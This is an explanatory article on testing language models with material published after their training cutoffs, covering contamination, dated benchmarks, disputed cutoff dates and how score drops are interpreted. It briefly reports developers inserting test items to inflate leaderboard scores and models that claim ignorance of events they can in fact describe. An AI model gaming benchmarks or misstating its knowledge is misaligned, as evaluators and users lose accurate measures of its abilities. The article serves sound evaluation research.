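# Testing AI models on data newer than their training cutoff, and what frequent retraining does to such tests

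## Training cutoffs and the tests built on them

A post-cutoff test measures a language model only on material that first appeared after the model's training data ends. Evaluators use such tests because models learn from enormous collections of public text, which often include the questions evaluators want to ask. A model may answer those questions correctly from memory alone.

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights, which a developer adjusts until the model predicts text well. In pretraining, the developer trains the model on a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and the model learns grammar, facts, programming and much else. In post-training, the developer adjusts the same weights on smaller, more selective data to make the model a usable assistant. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, describes Claude Sonnet 5.5 in these terms. The training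 data it lists includes public information from the internet, public and private datasets, text generated by other models, and possibly data from users who sent feedback or gave permission.

The training cutoff is the date a developer gives for the end of a model's training data. The release date, when users can first try the model, comes later. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists a training data cutoff of June 2026 and a release date of September 1, 2026. A snapshot is a version whose weights no longer change, so evaluators can test it again months later. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic commits to keeping the weights behind an existing model name unchanged and releasing any update under a new name, but warns that changes in the surrounding software can still shift behavior slightly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page also offers snapshots to keep a version fixed. A snapshot's cutoff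 therefore never changes, and developers reach a later cutoff by releasing another model.

### How test questions get into training data

A benchmark is a set of questions with an agreed way of scoring the answers. Researchers usually publish their benchmarks so that others can repeat the test, but this also makes the questions available to anyone collecting web text. *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses "contamination" for any improper overlap between training data and benchmark data, whether it arises in pretraining or post-training.

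*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual ways benchmark material gets into training data. Developers scrape the benchmark's own files, as well as blog posts, teaching materials and worked solutions that preserve the structure of a problem. They also fine-tune on question-and-answer sets that resemble the benchmark, and some deliberately include test items to climb a leaderboard. Excluding a benchmark is hard even for developers who want to, because, as *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out, copies spread quickly through repositories, forums and derivative datasets.

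Searching for exact copies of test items also misses a lot. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) finds reworded equivalents of test items in the training data of the model Olmo 3, which is open to inspection. Training on such equivalents can raise a model's accuracy even on benchmark items that have no equivalent in the data, while its accuracy on related control benchmarks mostly stays the same. For most commercial models, nobody outside the company can search the training data. But an evaluator does not need to see that data if all of it is older than the test question.

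### The eligibility rule

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, writes the rule as a formula. For a test item *t* and a model *m*:

*eligible(t, m)* if and only if *first public date of t* > *training cutoff of m*

A test item's date is when its underlying material first appeared. A software bug report that first appeared in May 2025 counts as a May item, even if a researcher added it to a benchmark in September.

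Whether a test item is post-cutoff depends on both the item's publication date and the model's training cutoff, and people tend to forget the second. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* puts the end of the training data at July 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and at January 2026 for Claude Opus 4.7. A programming problem published in August 2025 is therefore usable for testing Sonnet 4.5 but not Opus 4.7. When a developer releases a model with a later cutoff, a problem that was usable for the older model can be unusable for the new one, even though the problem hasn't changed. Calling a benchmark "post-cutoff" is therefore incomplete without naming the model.

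A comparison between models needs items newer than the latest cutoff among them. *BioStudyBench* (Li, Karim and Gensbigler, 2026) tested eight models on re-deriving the findings of biomedical studies. The latest cutoff in the group was June 2026, so the benchmark used only studies first published between July and September 2026. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a collection of 23,777 human-written puzzles, includes 254 from May 2026 onward. These are post-cutoff for six of the nine models tested, but not for the other three, whose developers state a June 2026 cutoff. Only 56 of the 254 are in the set that the models answered, and the paper presents the result only as a useful check.

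### Problems with a date on them

The simplest way to build such a test is to collect problems that are published regularly and record the date of each. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collected programming problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, three websites that hold regular public contests. It stored each problem's statement, a set of tests, the contest date and, where available, a reference solution. It left out problems with images and problems that accept several correct answers, because a program does the scoring by running the model's code on inputs the model has not seen and comparing the outputs. Where a website hid its tests, a language model wrote generators for new inputs. A problem counts as solved if the code passes every test, and problems have about 17 tests on average.

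By May 2024 the collection held 511 problems, the oldest from May 2023. To test a model, an evaluator scores it only on problems from contests held within a chosen window after its cutoff. For a model with no published cutoff, Jain and colleagues use the release date instead. This excludes some usable problems but is safe, because a model with fixed weights cannot have trained on data newer than its release.

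A dated collection stays useful only as long as someone keeps adding to it. According to systems-analysis.ru, a reference site, the latest public release of LiveCodeBench as of July 2026 contained 1,055 problems, ending in April 2025. The earliest cutoff among the eight models that Li and colleagues tested is September 2025, so under the eligibility rule that release has no usable problems for any of them. The evaluation company Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models for a different reason. Its *LiveCodeBench* (2026) page reports that scores have saturated, with the leader at 90.52%.

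*LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach beyond code to mathematics, reasoning, language, data analysis and instruction following. Many of its questions apply a mechanical operation to a recent text, so the evaluator already has the answer. In one task, a program adds misspellings to the abstract of a recent scientific preprint, and the model must restore the original. In another, the model must reorder the shuffled sentences of a new film's plot summary. Each update replaces about a sixth of the roughly 1,000 questions, and the newest sixth stays private for a month. By May 2026, *Position* (2026) counted 21 datasets in seven categories.

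This schedule is looser than the eligibility rule. Replacing all the questions takes about six months, and the competition questions in the original version came from the preceding 11 months. Claude Fable 5.1 was released only two or three months after its training cutoff, so a good part of a question set built this way could already have predated that cutoff on release day. Some of the tasks are program-generated logic puzzles, which have no source date. White and colleagues describe the benchmark as "contamination-limited", which seems as strong a claim as the design supports.

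### Facts that changed

In *AntiLeakBench*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2024) object that the new text used in both designs may contain old knowledge. A newly published exam question or coding problem can resemble one that circulated years earlier. Wu and colleagues instead build questions only from facts that changed after the cutoff.

The facts come from Wikidata, a public database that stores them as triples of subject, relation and object, with start and end times. A program groups the triples by subject and relation, sorts each group by start time, and looks for a new object after the model's cutoff. For example, the object for "Lionel Messi, member of sports team" changes from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami. The program discards cases where the new object is the same as the old one, such as when a player returns to a former club. It then searches the revision history of the relevant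 Wikipedia article for a version later than the change, and keeps that version if its summary mentions both the player and the club.

The model receives the article and a question built from a template, such as "Which sports team is Messi a member of?" In the multiple-choice form, one of the wrong options is the outdated answer, so the evaluator can see when a model has answered from its training data instead of the article. Harder versions add unrelated articles or require combining facts, as in "Who coaches the team that Messi plays for?" Human checkers judged 96.7% of the answers to the simple questions accurate.

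Wu and colleagues limit their benchmark to question answering because they see no reliable way to list the knowledge in a coding problem or a summarization task. The benchmark therefore mostly measures whether a model can read a document and base its answers on it.

Newer evidence supports the objection well, though in a slightly different form. Li and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol only the research questions of 2,131 biomedical papers published after its cutoff. The model reported no knowledge of 85% of the findings. Among the papers that had found an effect, it still got the direction and statistical significance right 83% of the time. Most of this is probably not contamination in any useful sense, since a well-read biologist could also guess the results of many studies. But it shows that a post-cutoff date rules out memory of the item, not informed guessing. Li and colleagues responded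 by screening out findings that GPT-6 Sol could predict and running every remaining task twice, with and without access to data. Without data the models still passed between 24% and 51% of the tasks, so the gain from adding data is more informative here than the raw score.

### Events that have since been decided

Evaluators can test a model's forecasting on events whose outcomes become known on a particular day, such as elections, court rulings and product launches. In a backtest, the model forecasts these events after they have happened, as if the date were earlier. The evaluator can score the forecast immediately because the outcome is already known.

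*WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) contains 345 questions of this kind, 97 from the prediction market Polymarket and the rest from news reports. Each question has an opening date, a date when it was decided, and a simulated forecast date, normally halfway between the other two. The model can search a fixed store of articles, but a filter hides any article not dated before the simulated date. The model then gives an answer with a probability and cites its sources.

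The filter controls only what the model can look up during the test, and the model may already have learned the outcome in training. Chi and colleagues therefore also drop any pairing of a model with a question that opened before that model's cutoff. Six models and 120 questions make 720 pairs, of which 525 remained. This rule is stricter than requiring only that the outcome came after the cutoff. A question that opened in March and was decided in July would pass the looser rule for a model with a May cutoff, even though two months of relevant news could be in its training data.

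A common score for these forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. One question in the set was whether ChatGPT would reach a billion users, and the answer was no. A model that gave "yes" a probability of 0.3 would score (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09. If the answer had been yes, the same forecast would have scored (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. Always answering 0.5 scores 0.25 on every question.

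When there are several questions, the evaluator averages their scores. Suppose the same model gives a probability of 0.9 to an event that happens, which scores 0.01, and 0.6 to one that does not, which scores 0.36. With the 0.09 from the ChatGPT question, the mean is (0.09 + 0.01 + 0.36) / 3, or about 0.153. If the outcome of the ChatGPT question was in the training data, and the model therefore says 0.02 instead of 0.3, that question scores 0.0004 and the mean falls to about 0.123. The leaked answer improves the mean score by about a fifth, even though the model is no better at forecasting.

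Under this score, exaggerating a forecast makes its expected result worse. If the true chance of an event is *q*, a forecast of *p* has an expected score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is smallest when *p* equals *q*.

### What has to be true for the method to work

All of these tests assume that the item's date is right, that the cutoff is right, and that no later information reaches the model by another route. How serious a dating mistake is depends on its direction. An evaluator who dates an item too early or a cutoff too late will throw out usable items, while one who dates an item too late or a cutoff too early will let in contaminated ones.

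An item's date should be the day its content first became public, which can be well before its official publication. Li and colleagues traced each paper across preprint servers and journal websites, and dropped 95 candidates because they had earlier preprints. Jarmak describes harder cases in software, such as a bug that people discussed in a public chat before anyone filed a report, or a provider with private access to material before its publication. Facts that changed can raise the same problem. For example, a club may announce a transfer weeks before the player's contract begins.

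Developers sometimes publish more than one cutoff date for a model. Anthropic's *Choosing a model* page gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a training data cutoff of July 2025 and a "reliable knowledge cutoff" of January 2025, the date up to which its knowledge is most extensive. The eligibility rule should use the July date, because using January would admit six months of items that the training data may well contain. A published training data cutoff can also be wrong, and Jarmak notes that a provider may state one without saying whether it covers later rounds of tuning.

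The remaining leaks occur during the test, mainly through search, because a model with unrestricted web access can find the answer. Li and colleagues switched off general web search, blocked the target papers by name, removed links to later papers that cite them, and rechecked the date of every record their tools returned. The rechecking was necessary because the source databases' dates were unreliable. For example, a record with missing information could carry a default date of January 1. Even with these precautions, they do not guarantee that every source the models could reach was free of the answers.

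## Whether a published cutoff marks the true end of a model's knowledge

Evaluators use a published cutoff as the boundary of a test, but developers publish it to tell users when a model's answers may start to be out of date, as Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. The cutoff does not guarantee that the training data contains nothing later, and some developers may be giving the cutoff for the pretraining data only.

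Four dates matter for a post-cutoff test: the published cutoff, the end of the web crawl (the automated collection of web pages), the last day on which the developer collected data for any stage of training, and the release date. Outsiders have usually known only the published cutoff and the release date. For general-purpose models put on the EU market from August 2025 onward, the EU's AI Act requires developers to complete the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The form covers every stage of training, and developers must state on it when they last collected or obtained data.

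### The four dates for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's model page for GPT-6 Astra gives a knowledge cutoff of April 30, 2026. The other three dates come from the EU form, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

| Event | Date | Days before release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published cutoff | April 30, 2026 | 126 |
| End of web crawl | about May 2026 | roughly 95 to 125 |
| Last data collected | August 6, 2026 | 28 |
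| Release | September 3, 2026 | 0 |

OpenAI words the August date oddly, as "some data collected no later than 6 August 2026". Since the form requires the latest collection date, this most naturally means that OpenAI was still collecting some data until about then, 98 days after the published April cutoff. An evaluator who relies on the April date would treat a programming problem from July 20 as unseen, but OpenAI's disclosure doesn't rule out that the problem is in the training data.

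GPT-6 Astra doesn't necessarily know about events up to August, since a textbook collected in August could be ten years old. OpenAI also worked with experienced professionals to create examples of knowledge work, and an example spreadsheet that an accountant prepared in July need not contain any news from July. OpenAI doesn't disclose how much of the data it collected after April, or what that data is about. April 30 is therefore not a safe boundary for a test, though it may well be a fair description of where the model's general knowledge of the world ends.

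Li and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra, on the biomedical benchmark from the previous section. They drew its tasks from a shortlist of 2,131 papers, 913 of which first appeared in July 2026, when OpenAI was still collecting data. They chose papers based on published cutoffs, and they warn that such cutoffs cannot rule out exposure through post-training.

Their own figures are weakly reassuring. Given only the research question, GPT-6 Sol matched 85% of the positive findings in the July papers, 82% in August and 83% in September. If many of the July papers had been in its training data, its July score would probably stand out more. But these results are for Sol, not Astra, and the findings were so easy to guess that memory could have raised the score only slightly.

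### How later information gets in

Post-training is the most obvious way for information from after the pretraining cutoff to enter a model, because it comes last. Developers collect people's preferences between answers, write new example tasks and correct weaknesses they found in earlier versions. Paleka and colleagues note that preference data collected after the pretraining cutoff can leak a small amount of information about later events.

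Conversations with users are another source. OpenAI reports that it did not train GPT-6 Astra on interactions with that model, but that it may use conversations from products such as ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, subject to users' privacy settings. People paste in the day's news, bugs they are trying to fix, and test questions, so an evaluator who tries a new question in ChatGPT could be supplying it to a later model.

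Developers also train on synthetic text written by other models. If one of those models has a later cutoff than the main training data, its text can include later facts even if the developer crawled no pages from that period. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources of synthetic data. These belong to an earlier generation, so they are unlikely to be the main problem. OpenAI also used unnamed specialized models, both internal and third-party, and outsiders cannot check their cutoffs.

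A system prompt, the set of standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message, can give it information about events after its cutoff without changing its weights. Willison (2026) published a passage from the system prompt of Claude Opus 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a news article about the launch, lists the model's knowledge cutoff as May 2026. According to the passage, Anthropic released two other models on June 9, suspended access to them on June 12 because of US export controls, and restored it on July 1. The passage explicitly describes these events as falling after the training data cutoff. Paleka and colleagues describe an earlier case, in which the prompt for Anthropic's chat website reportedly mentioned the January 2025 US presidential inauguration to a model with a November 2024 cutoff.

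Evaluators can easily avoid this leak by testing through the programming interface, where they control the whole prompt. On a chat website, the model also receives hidden instructions, which the company can change at any time after release. Anthropic runs some of its safety tests both on its chat website and through its programming interface, where the model receives no added instructions.

### Two cutoffs for the same model

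Anthropic defines a model's reliable knowledge cutoff as the date up to which its knowledge is most extensive. This date can fall well before the model's training data cutoff. The gap was six months for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it varies a lot between models. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Models overview* lists dates two months apart for Claude Opus 4.1 (January and March 2025) and five months apart for Claude Haiku 4.5 (February and July 2025). The May 2026 version lists January 2026 as both dates for Claude Opus 4.7, but August 2025 and January 2026 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

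Such a gap probably exists partly because people keep writing about an event for months or years. A crawl that ends in July therefore contains far less about June than a later crawl would. The model was trained on some text about June, but not enough to answer questions about it reliably.

The reliable cutoff and the training data cutoff are easy to confuse, even for Anthropic, which defined them. Anthropic wrote on a help page that it trained Sonnet 4.6 on data up until August 2025, but that is the model's reliable cutoff. The date given for Haiku 4.5 on the same page, July 2025, is its training data cutoff. An evaluator using that page would have the right boundary for Haiku but one five months too early for Sonnet. By October 2026, Anthropic listed a single date, June 2026, for each of its four current models in the overview and referred readers elsewhere for the two separate cutoffs.

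### Measuring the effective cutoff from documents

If published dates are this loose, it would be useful to measure the end of a model's knowledge directly. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, did this by checking which version of a changing document a model finds most predictable. Their measure is perplexity. A model reads a text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and assigns a probability to each token before seeing it. If *pᵢ* is the probability it gave to the *i*-th of *N* tokens, then

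*perplexity* = exp( −(1/*N*) · Σ ln *pᵢ* )

A model that gives every token in a text a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10 on that text, and one that gives every token 1/5 has a perplexity of 5. Text that resembles the training data tends to have lower perplexity.

Cheng and colleagues took 5,000 of the most frequently edited Wikipedia articles and retrieved a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each version, discarded the most extreme values and averaged the rest by month. They took the month with the lowest average as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. They defined effective cutoffs separately for each source because a model may have been trained on a recent copy of one and an old copy of another. Their second source was New York Times articles, with 500 for each month from January 2016 to July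 2020.

The method works well on models whose true cutoff is known. Three older model families, Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J, were all trained on the same public dataset, which contains a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020. Their perplexity on Wikipedia dropped noticeably around that month. Their perplexity on the newspaper articles began to rise in early 2020, when the dataset's web crawls end.

For newer models, the effective cutoff differed from the published one. The training data for RedPajama includes a full copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, yet the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia was in mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues could explain this because the data is public. More than 80% of its Wikipedia text came from versions older than 2023, mostly through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Even a new crawl collects old copies of Wikipedia articles from other websites. Developers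 try to remove duplicates, but their programs miss copies that differ only in spacing or in the numbering of citations. Old copies can remain even when developers exclude Wikipedia's own website, as FalconRW's did. That model still best matched Wikipedia as it stood around January 2020.

For its article *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), Ai2, the institute that makes the open Olmo models, tried the same method on some closed commercial models. The researchers could not verify the results because they couldn't look at the models' training data.

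Most of these errors put the published cutoff later than the effective one. That is a problem for someone who wants current tax advice, but it doesn't contaminate a test. Replacing the published cutoff with a measured one would be dangerous, though. RedPajama's effective cutoff is in 2019, but its developers also trained it on Wikipedia text from 2023. An evaluator who used 2019 as the boundary would include years of material in the test that the model has already seen. The measurement finds the version of a source on which the model has the lowest perplexity, and a small amount of later text barely changes the result.

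### Measuring it from dated events

*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) needs only a model's answers, so it also works on commercial models. It has 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, about seven per week. One question is about the date of the actor Adan Canto's death. A language model drafted about 8,400 questions from news reports, and the researchers kept those that nobody could reliably have answered before the event. The same language model also scores each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct one. Its scores agreed well with those of two human raters on a sample of 500 questions.

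They then put the scores in order of event date and look for sudden drops. An algorithm divides the sequence into stretches with different average scores, adding a division only if it improves the fit by more than a fixed penalty. The researchers don't have to decide in advance how many drops to look for.

| Model | Developer's cutoff | Drops found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 |
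| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2023 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 snapshot) | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | September 2021, April 2022 |

Many models' scores drop at more than one date. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events between then and December 2024, and 0.05 on later events. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that these partial cutoffs may correspond to separate phases of training, with a large first round ending in early 2023 and smaller additions later.

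I doubt this is the whole explanation. In their results, at least eleven models from nine developers have a first drop in the second half of February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have all ended a phase of training in the same fortnight. A shared cause seems more likely, such as a change in how hard the questions are from that point on, or in how much web text the developers could collect. The final drop for each model is better evidence, since those dates differ between models and often fall near the developer's own cutoff.

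GPT-3.5 Turbo is the most worrying case for post-cutoff tests. Its scores fell at the declared cutoff and again seven months later, which suggests that it had some knowledge of events in between. The reliable knowledge of gpt-oss-120b, by contrast, ended ten months before its declared cutoff. Asking a model for its cutoff does not help. When the researchers asked gpt-oss-120b, the reply was September 2021.

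Developers train models to decline questions about events after a certain date, and this method scores a refusal the same as ignorance. Better questions would not fix this. GPT-4o declined 99% of the questions about events after its October 2023 drop, so that drop may partly reflect how OpenAI trained the model to respond. Small amounts of knowledge from after the cutoff are also hard to detect. In one model that Pęzik and colleagues examined closely, 7.9% of the answers about events after the cutoff received full marks, which they attribute to lucky guesses and scoring errors. The results would look much the same if the model really knew about one later event in thirty.

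### Biden, Xi and GPT-4o

A model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it. Paleka and colleagues asked the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023. The model answered that it had no public record of a specific meeting, as expected with an October 2023 cutoff. When they asked again with a system prompt stating that the cutoff was November 2023, the model correctly answered that the two had met on November 15 at a summit in San Francisco. The meeting was not announced until November 8.

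This looks like a clear case of knowledge from after the cutoff, but Paleka and colleagues say in a footnote that they cannot confirm it. News reports were already discussing a possible visit by Xi in October, and the model could have guessed the most likely date. Their doubt seems right to me, because a single question with a predictable answer can't show whether the model remembered the answer or inferred it. A more convincing test would state the same false cutoff before each of several hundred questions whose answers nobody could have inferred, like the one about Adan Canto's death. The example does show that a model's refusal to discuss a period is poor evidence that it knows nothing about it.

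### Buffers and the release date

The simplest precaution is to use only items from at least a few months after the published cutoff. Paleka and colleagues consider this buffer prudent and think it might solve the problem in practice. But they also noted in 2025 that developers were releasing models sooner after their cutoffs, so a buffer of a few months would end at the release date anyway.

For GPT-6 Astra, a three-month buffer after the published cutoff ends on July 30, which is too short because the last reported data collection was a week later. A four-month buffer ends on August 30, four days before release. For Claude Fable 5.1, even a two-month buffer takes up nearly all the time between its June cutoff and its September 1 release. Choosing a buffer also means guessing how far past the cutoff the training data could extend, and the evaluator usually can't check that guess.

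For models without a published cutoff, LiveCodeBench uses the release date as the boundary. This avoids guessing where a model's knowledge ends, but it leaves fewer test items. About three quarters of the papers on Li and colleagues' shortlist appeared in July or August, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so a release-date boundary would exclude them.

The rule holds for the weights a developer released that day, so the evaluator has to know those are the weights being tested. This is easy with open-weight models, because anyone can keep a copy of the file. With hosted models, it depends on the model name in the request. Anthropic explains in its 2025 documentation that an alias, a short name without a date, automatically switches to the newest snapshot, typically within a week of its release. An evaluator who used an alias and the original release date could test a newer model against an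 old boundary.

A hosted model's results can change considerably within months. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested whether models can detect fabricated citations, mostly using model names that did not pin a version, and repeated part of the work four months later. Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7.2% of genuine citations in May 2026 and 15.4% of the same set in September. Retraining could explain the increase, but so could a change in the surrounding software, since Kim and colleagues reached the model through an intermediary. An evaluator who sees only the answers cannot tell which explanation is right, so it makes sense to request a dated snapshot where one exists and to record the test date.

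Where a developer has completed the EU form, testers can use the last collection date as a boundary, which falls between the published cutoff and the release date. It carries more weight than a date on a product page because the European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for failing to comply. For GPT-6 Astra, using this date instead of the release date would make another 28 days of material usable. I would still prefer the release date for a test where contamination would be a serious problem. The form asks when the developer "collected/obtained" data, and it's unclear whether that includes text the developer generated itself. OpenAI's summary also covers later releases of GPT-6 Astra, but the Commission requires an update only every six months unless new data materially changes the summary. A later version could therefore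 contain data from after August 6 before the form shows it.

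## What a fall in scores after the cutoff shows

Evaluators also use training cutoffs to look for contamination. They score a model on items from both sides of its cutoff, and if it does worse on the newer ones, they often conclude that it had memorized the older ones. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. The model scores higher on items from before its training cutoff than on items from after it.
2. The two sets of items are otherwise alike. In particular, the newer ones are no harder.
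3. The model is as well equipped to work out an answer for a newer item as for an older one.
4. Therefore the higher score comes from having older items, or their answers, in the training data.

Researchers usually discuss the second premise but not the third. Many also argue the reverse, treating equal scores on data from before and after the cutoff as evidence that a benchmark is uncontaminated.

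### GPT-4 and the copies on GitHub

Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) made the first large study of this kind in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*. They treated the cutoff as a natural experiment, since it divides the test items into groups without researchers assigning them. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo both had a cutoff of September 2021. Horace He had already reported on Twitter that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy pre-2021 problems from the contest website Codeforces, and none of ten recent easy ones.

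Roberts and colleagues collected Codeforces problems from 2010 to 2023, with 6,738 from before the cutoff and 1,378 from after it. They also used Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing a program. They had 765 of its puzzles from before the cutoff and 72 from after it, and neither model solved any of the 72.

Scores might fall after the cutoff because newer problems are harder, so the researchers added a second measurement. For each problem, they counted how often its name or number appeared in public code on the code-sharing site GitHub. Memorization should make widely copied problems easier for a model, but only if the copies were in its training data. They estimated how the odds of passing a test changed with the logarithm of this count, after adjusting for the problem's difficulty rating. An odds ratio of 1 means the odds did not change with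 the count.

| Problems | Model | Odds ratio before cutoff | Odds ratio after cutoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codeforces | GPT-4 | 1.045 | 1.000 |
| Codeforces | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.025 | 1.014 |
| Project Euler | GPT-4 | 1.478 | none solved |
| Project Euler | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.277 | none solved |

GPT-4's result on Codeforces is the most convincing. The effect is small, but the 95% interval for newer problems (0.986 to 1.014) excludes 1.045, and greater difficulty alone would not obviously remove the link between GitHub copies and success. The two intervals for GPT-3.5 Turbo overlap, so that evidence is much weaker. Project Euler adds less than it seems to, because copies and success cannot be related where a model solves none of the problems.

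The problems did change, "as in all natural datasets collected over time," according to the slides for the conference version, *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?* (2024). For example, the median input in the public Codeforces tests grew from 18 characters before the cutoff to 38 after it. Roberts and colleagues also could not rule out an unmeasured factor that affects both a problem's chance of being in the training data and a model's success on it.

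### DeepSeek on LeetCode

LiveCodeBench's first results, which Jain and colleagues published in 2024, included a much larger drop. A DeepSeek base model solved about 60% of LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none from September 2023, the month DeepSeek released its models. GPT-4o, whose cutoff was around November 2023, also did worse on LeetCode problems from that month onward. Codestral, a coding model, scored 36.5% on problems from before February 2024 and 28.3% on later ones.

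Jain and colleagues could check the second premise by comparing other problems and other models. Scores on AtCoder problems from the same months were fairly steady, and several other models, including GPT-4 Turbo, showed no drastic change over the period. GPT-4 Turbo is a useful comparison because its cutoff, April 2023, came before the oldest problem in the collection. If LeetCode's problems had become much harder between May and September, its scores should have fallen too. Memorization is therefore by far the best explanation for DeepSeek's drop. The evidence that Codestral memorized problems is weaker, since somewhat harder problems could easily lower a model's score by eight points.

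### When newer items are harder

Researchers still draw the inference without such comparisons. *Perish or Flourish?* (2026) divided programming tasks into six periods and tested GPT-4o on them in four languages. In Java it passed 52.0% of the tasks from before its cutoff but only 32.8% of the later ones. In Scala the figures were 35.8% and 21.6%. The paper treats these drops as a sign of possible contamination. In OCaml and Haskell the pass rate was low throughout and did not fall, which the paper attributes to the small amount of training data in those languages. Harder tasks after the cutoff would produce much the same pattern, because a model that already fails most Haskell tasks has little room to get worse. Testing a second model with a different cutoff would have helped distinguish the two explanations, but this analysis covered only GPT-4o.

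In *Puzzling-Bench*, scores on the newest puzzles, from May 2026 onward, dropped even for the three models with June 2026 cutoffs (Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Grok 4.7). *Puzzling-Bench* concludes that exposure cannot explain these three drops, and suggests that recent puzzles may be harder. That conclusion is a little hasty, because training data often contains little web text about the last months before a model's cutoff, and many of the May puzzles may be missing from it. With only 56 new puzzles, each model's score also has a standard error of about 7 points, and only the three largest drops among the nine models exceed twice the standard error of the difference.

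### The same papers, two kinds of question

The wording of the questions also matters. For *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) collected 20,277 mathematics and physics preprints from May 2023 to June 2025. They used o4-mini to turn theorems from these papers into single-answer questions that take more than five steps of reasoning. After automatic and human checks, 1,643 questions from 1,098 papers remained, spread roughly evenly over the 26 months. Eight models, two from each of four families, answered them. The models' training cutoffs fell between October 2023 and January 2025.

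On average, accuracy was 2.19 percentage points higher on questions from papers after the cutoff (95% interval 0.61 to 3.78). All eight models scored higher on the later questions in physics. In mathematics six did, while Llama 3.3 70B fell by 5.2 points and o3-mini by 3.5. There is clearly no general drop, although the study has two weaknesses. The interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the 16 combinations of model and subject as independent although all eight models answered the same questions. The model that wrote the questions also graded the answers and was one of the eight.

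Zhang and colleagues then tested models on the same material by removing five meaningful terms from each paper's abstract and having the models fill in the gaps. On 400 of the papers, three of the models scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower on the newer ones. On papers from an earlier benchmark, RealMath, three older models scored 3.5 to 5.3 points lower on the newer ones. These drops are modest, and without margins of error the smallest could be noise.

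They also reversed the procedure, starting from material where others had found a drop. They used o4-mini to rewrite 400 LiveCodeBench problems, changing the story, the names and the test values but keeping the algorithm. GPT-4 and GPT-4o no longer showed a clear drop on the rewritten problems. Rewriting multiple-choice questions about dated events on Wikipedia reduced the drop but did not always remove it. The table gives the change in accuracy after the cutoff, in percentage points, and how far rewriting shifted it.

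| Model | Original questions | Rewritten questions | Shift from rewriting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −2.65 | −0.62 | +2.03 |
| GPT-4 | −1.04 | +2.81 | +3.85 |
| GPT-4o mini | −7.59 | −4.99 | +2.60 |

Zhang and colleagues think that the models no longer recognize text from their training data after another model has transformed it. They tested this on Olmo 2 because its training data is public, so they could confirm that it included the papers they used. For the eight models above, they can only presume this. They found 40 suitable papers, wrote one question of each kind about every paper, and used influence functions, which estimate how much each training document contributed to a particular answer. In a sample of 10,000 training documents, the source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in questions but only 17.5% of the generated ones. This fits their explanation,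 but it does not show that scores stay level across a cutoff, because all 40 papers come from before it.

*Test of Time* is the strongest evidence against the reverse argument, that the lack of a drop shows a lack of contamination. The models had probably trained on many of the older papers, yet they scored equally well on questions from older and newer ones. Zhang and colleagues say that the lack of a drop doesn't rule out contamination. They also suggest that newer preprints may include more trivial results, which would make the later questions easier and could hide a drop.

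The LiveCodeBench experiment supports the original argument. If the newer problems had been inherently harder, changing the story and the names should not have removed the drop. The drop disappeared, which suggests that familiar wording had been helping with the older problems, provided that o4-mini kept the difficulty the same.

### Recency

GPT-4o mini's remaining drop of five points on rewritten event questions is expected, because a model trained on text about an event can answer questions about it in any wording. For questions about current affairs, that is legitimate knowledge. Recency is the legitimate advantage a model has on matters close to its cutoff, because it has more information about that time.

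Suppose a model with a June cutoff forecasts a central bank's interest rate decisions. Its training data includes the current rate, the latest inflation figures and committee members' recent statements. Most of this information will be out of date by the following March, so the model should forecast the July decision better than the March one, even though its training data contains neither outcome.

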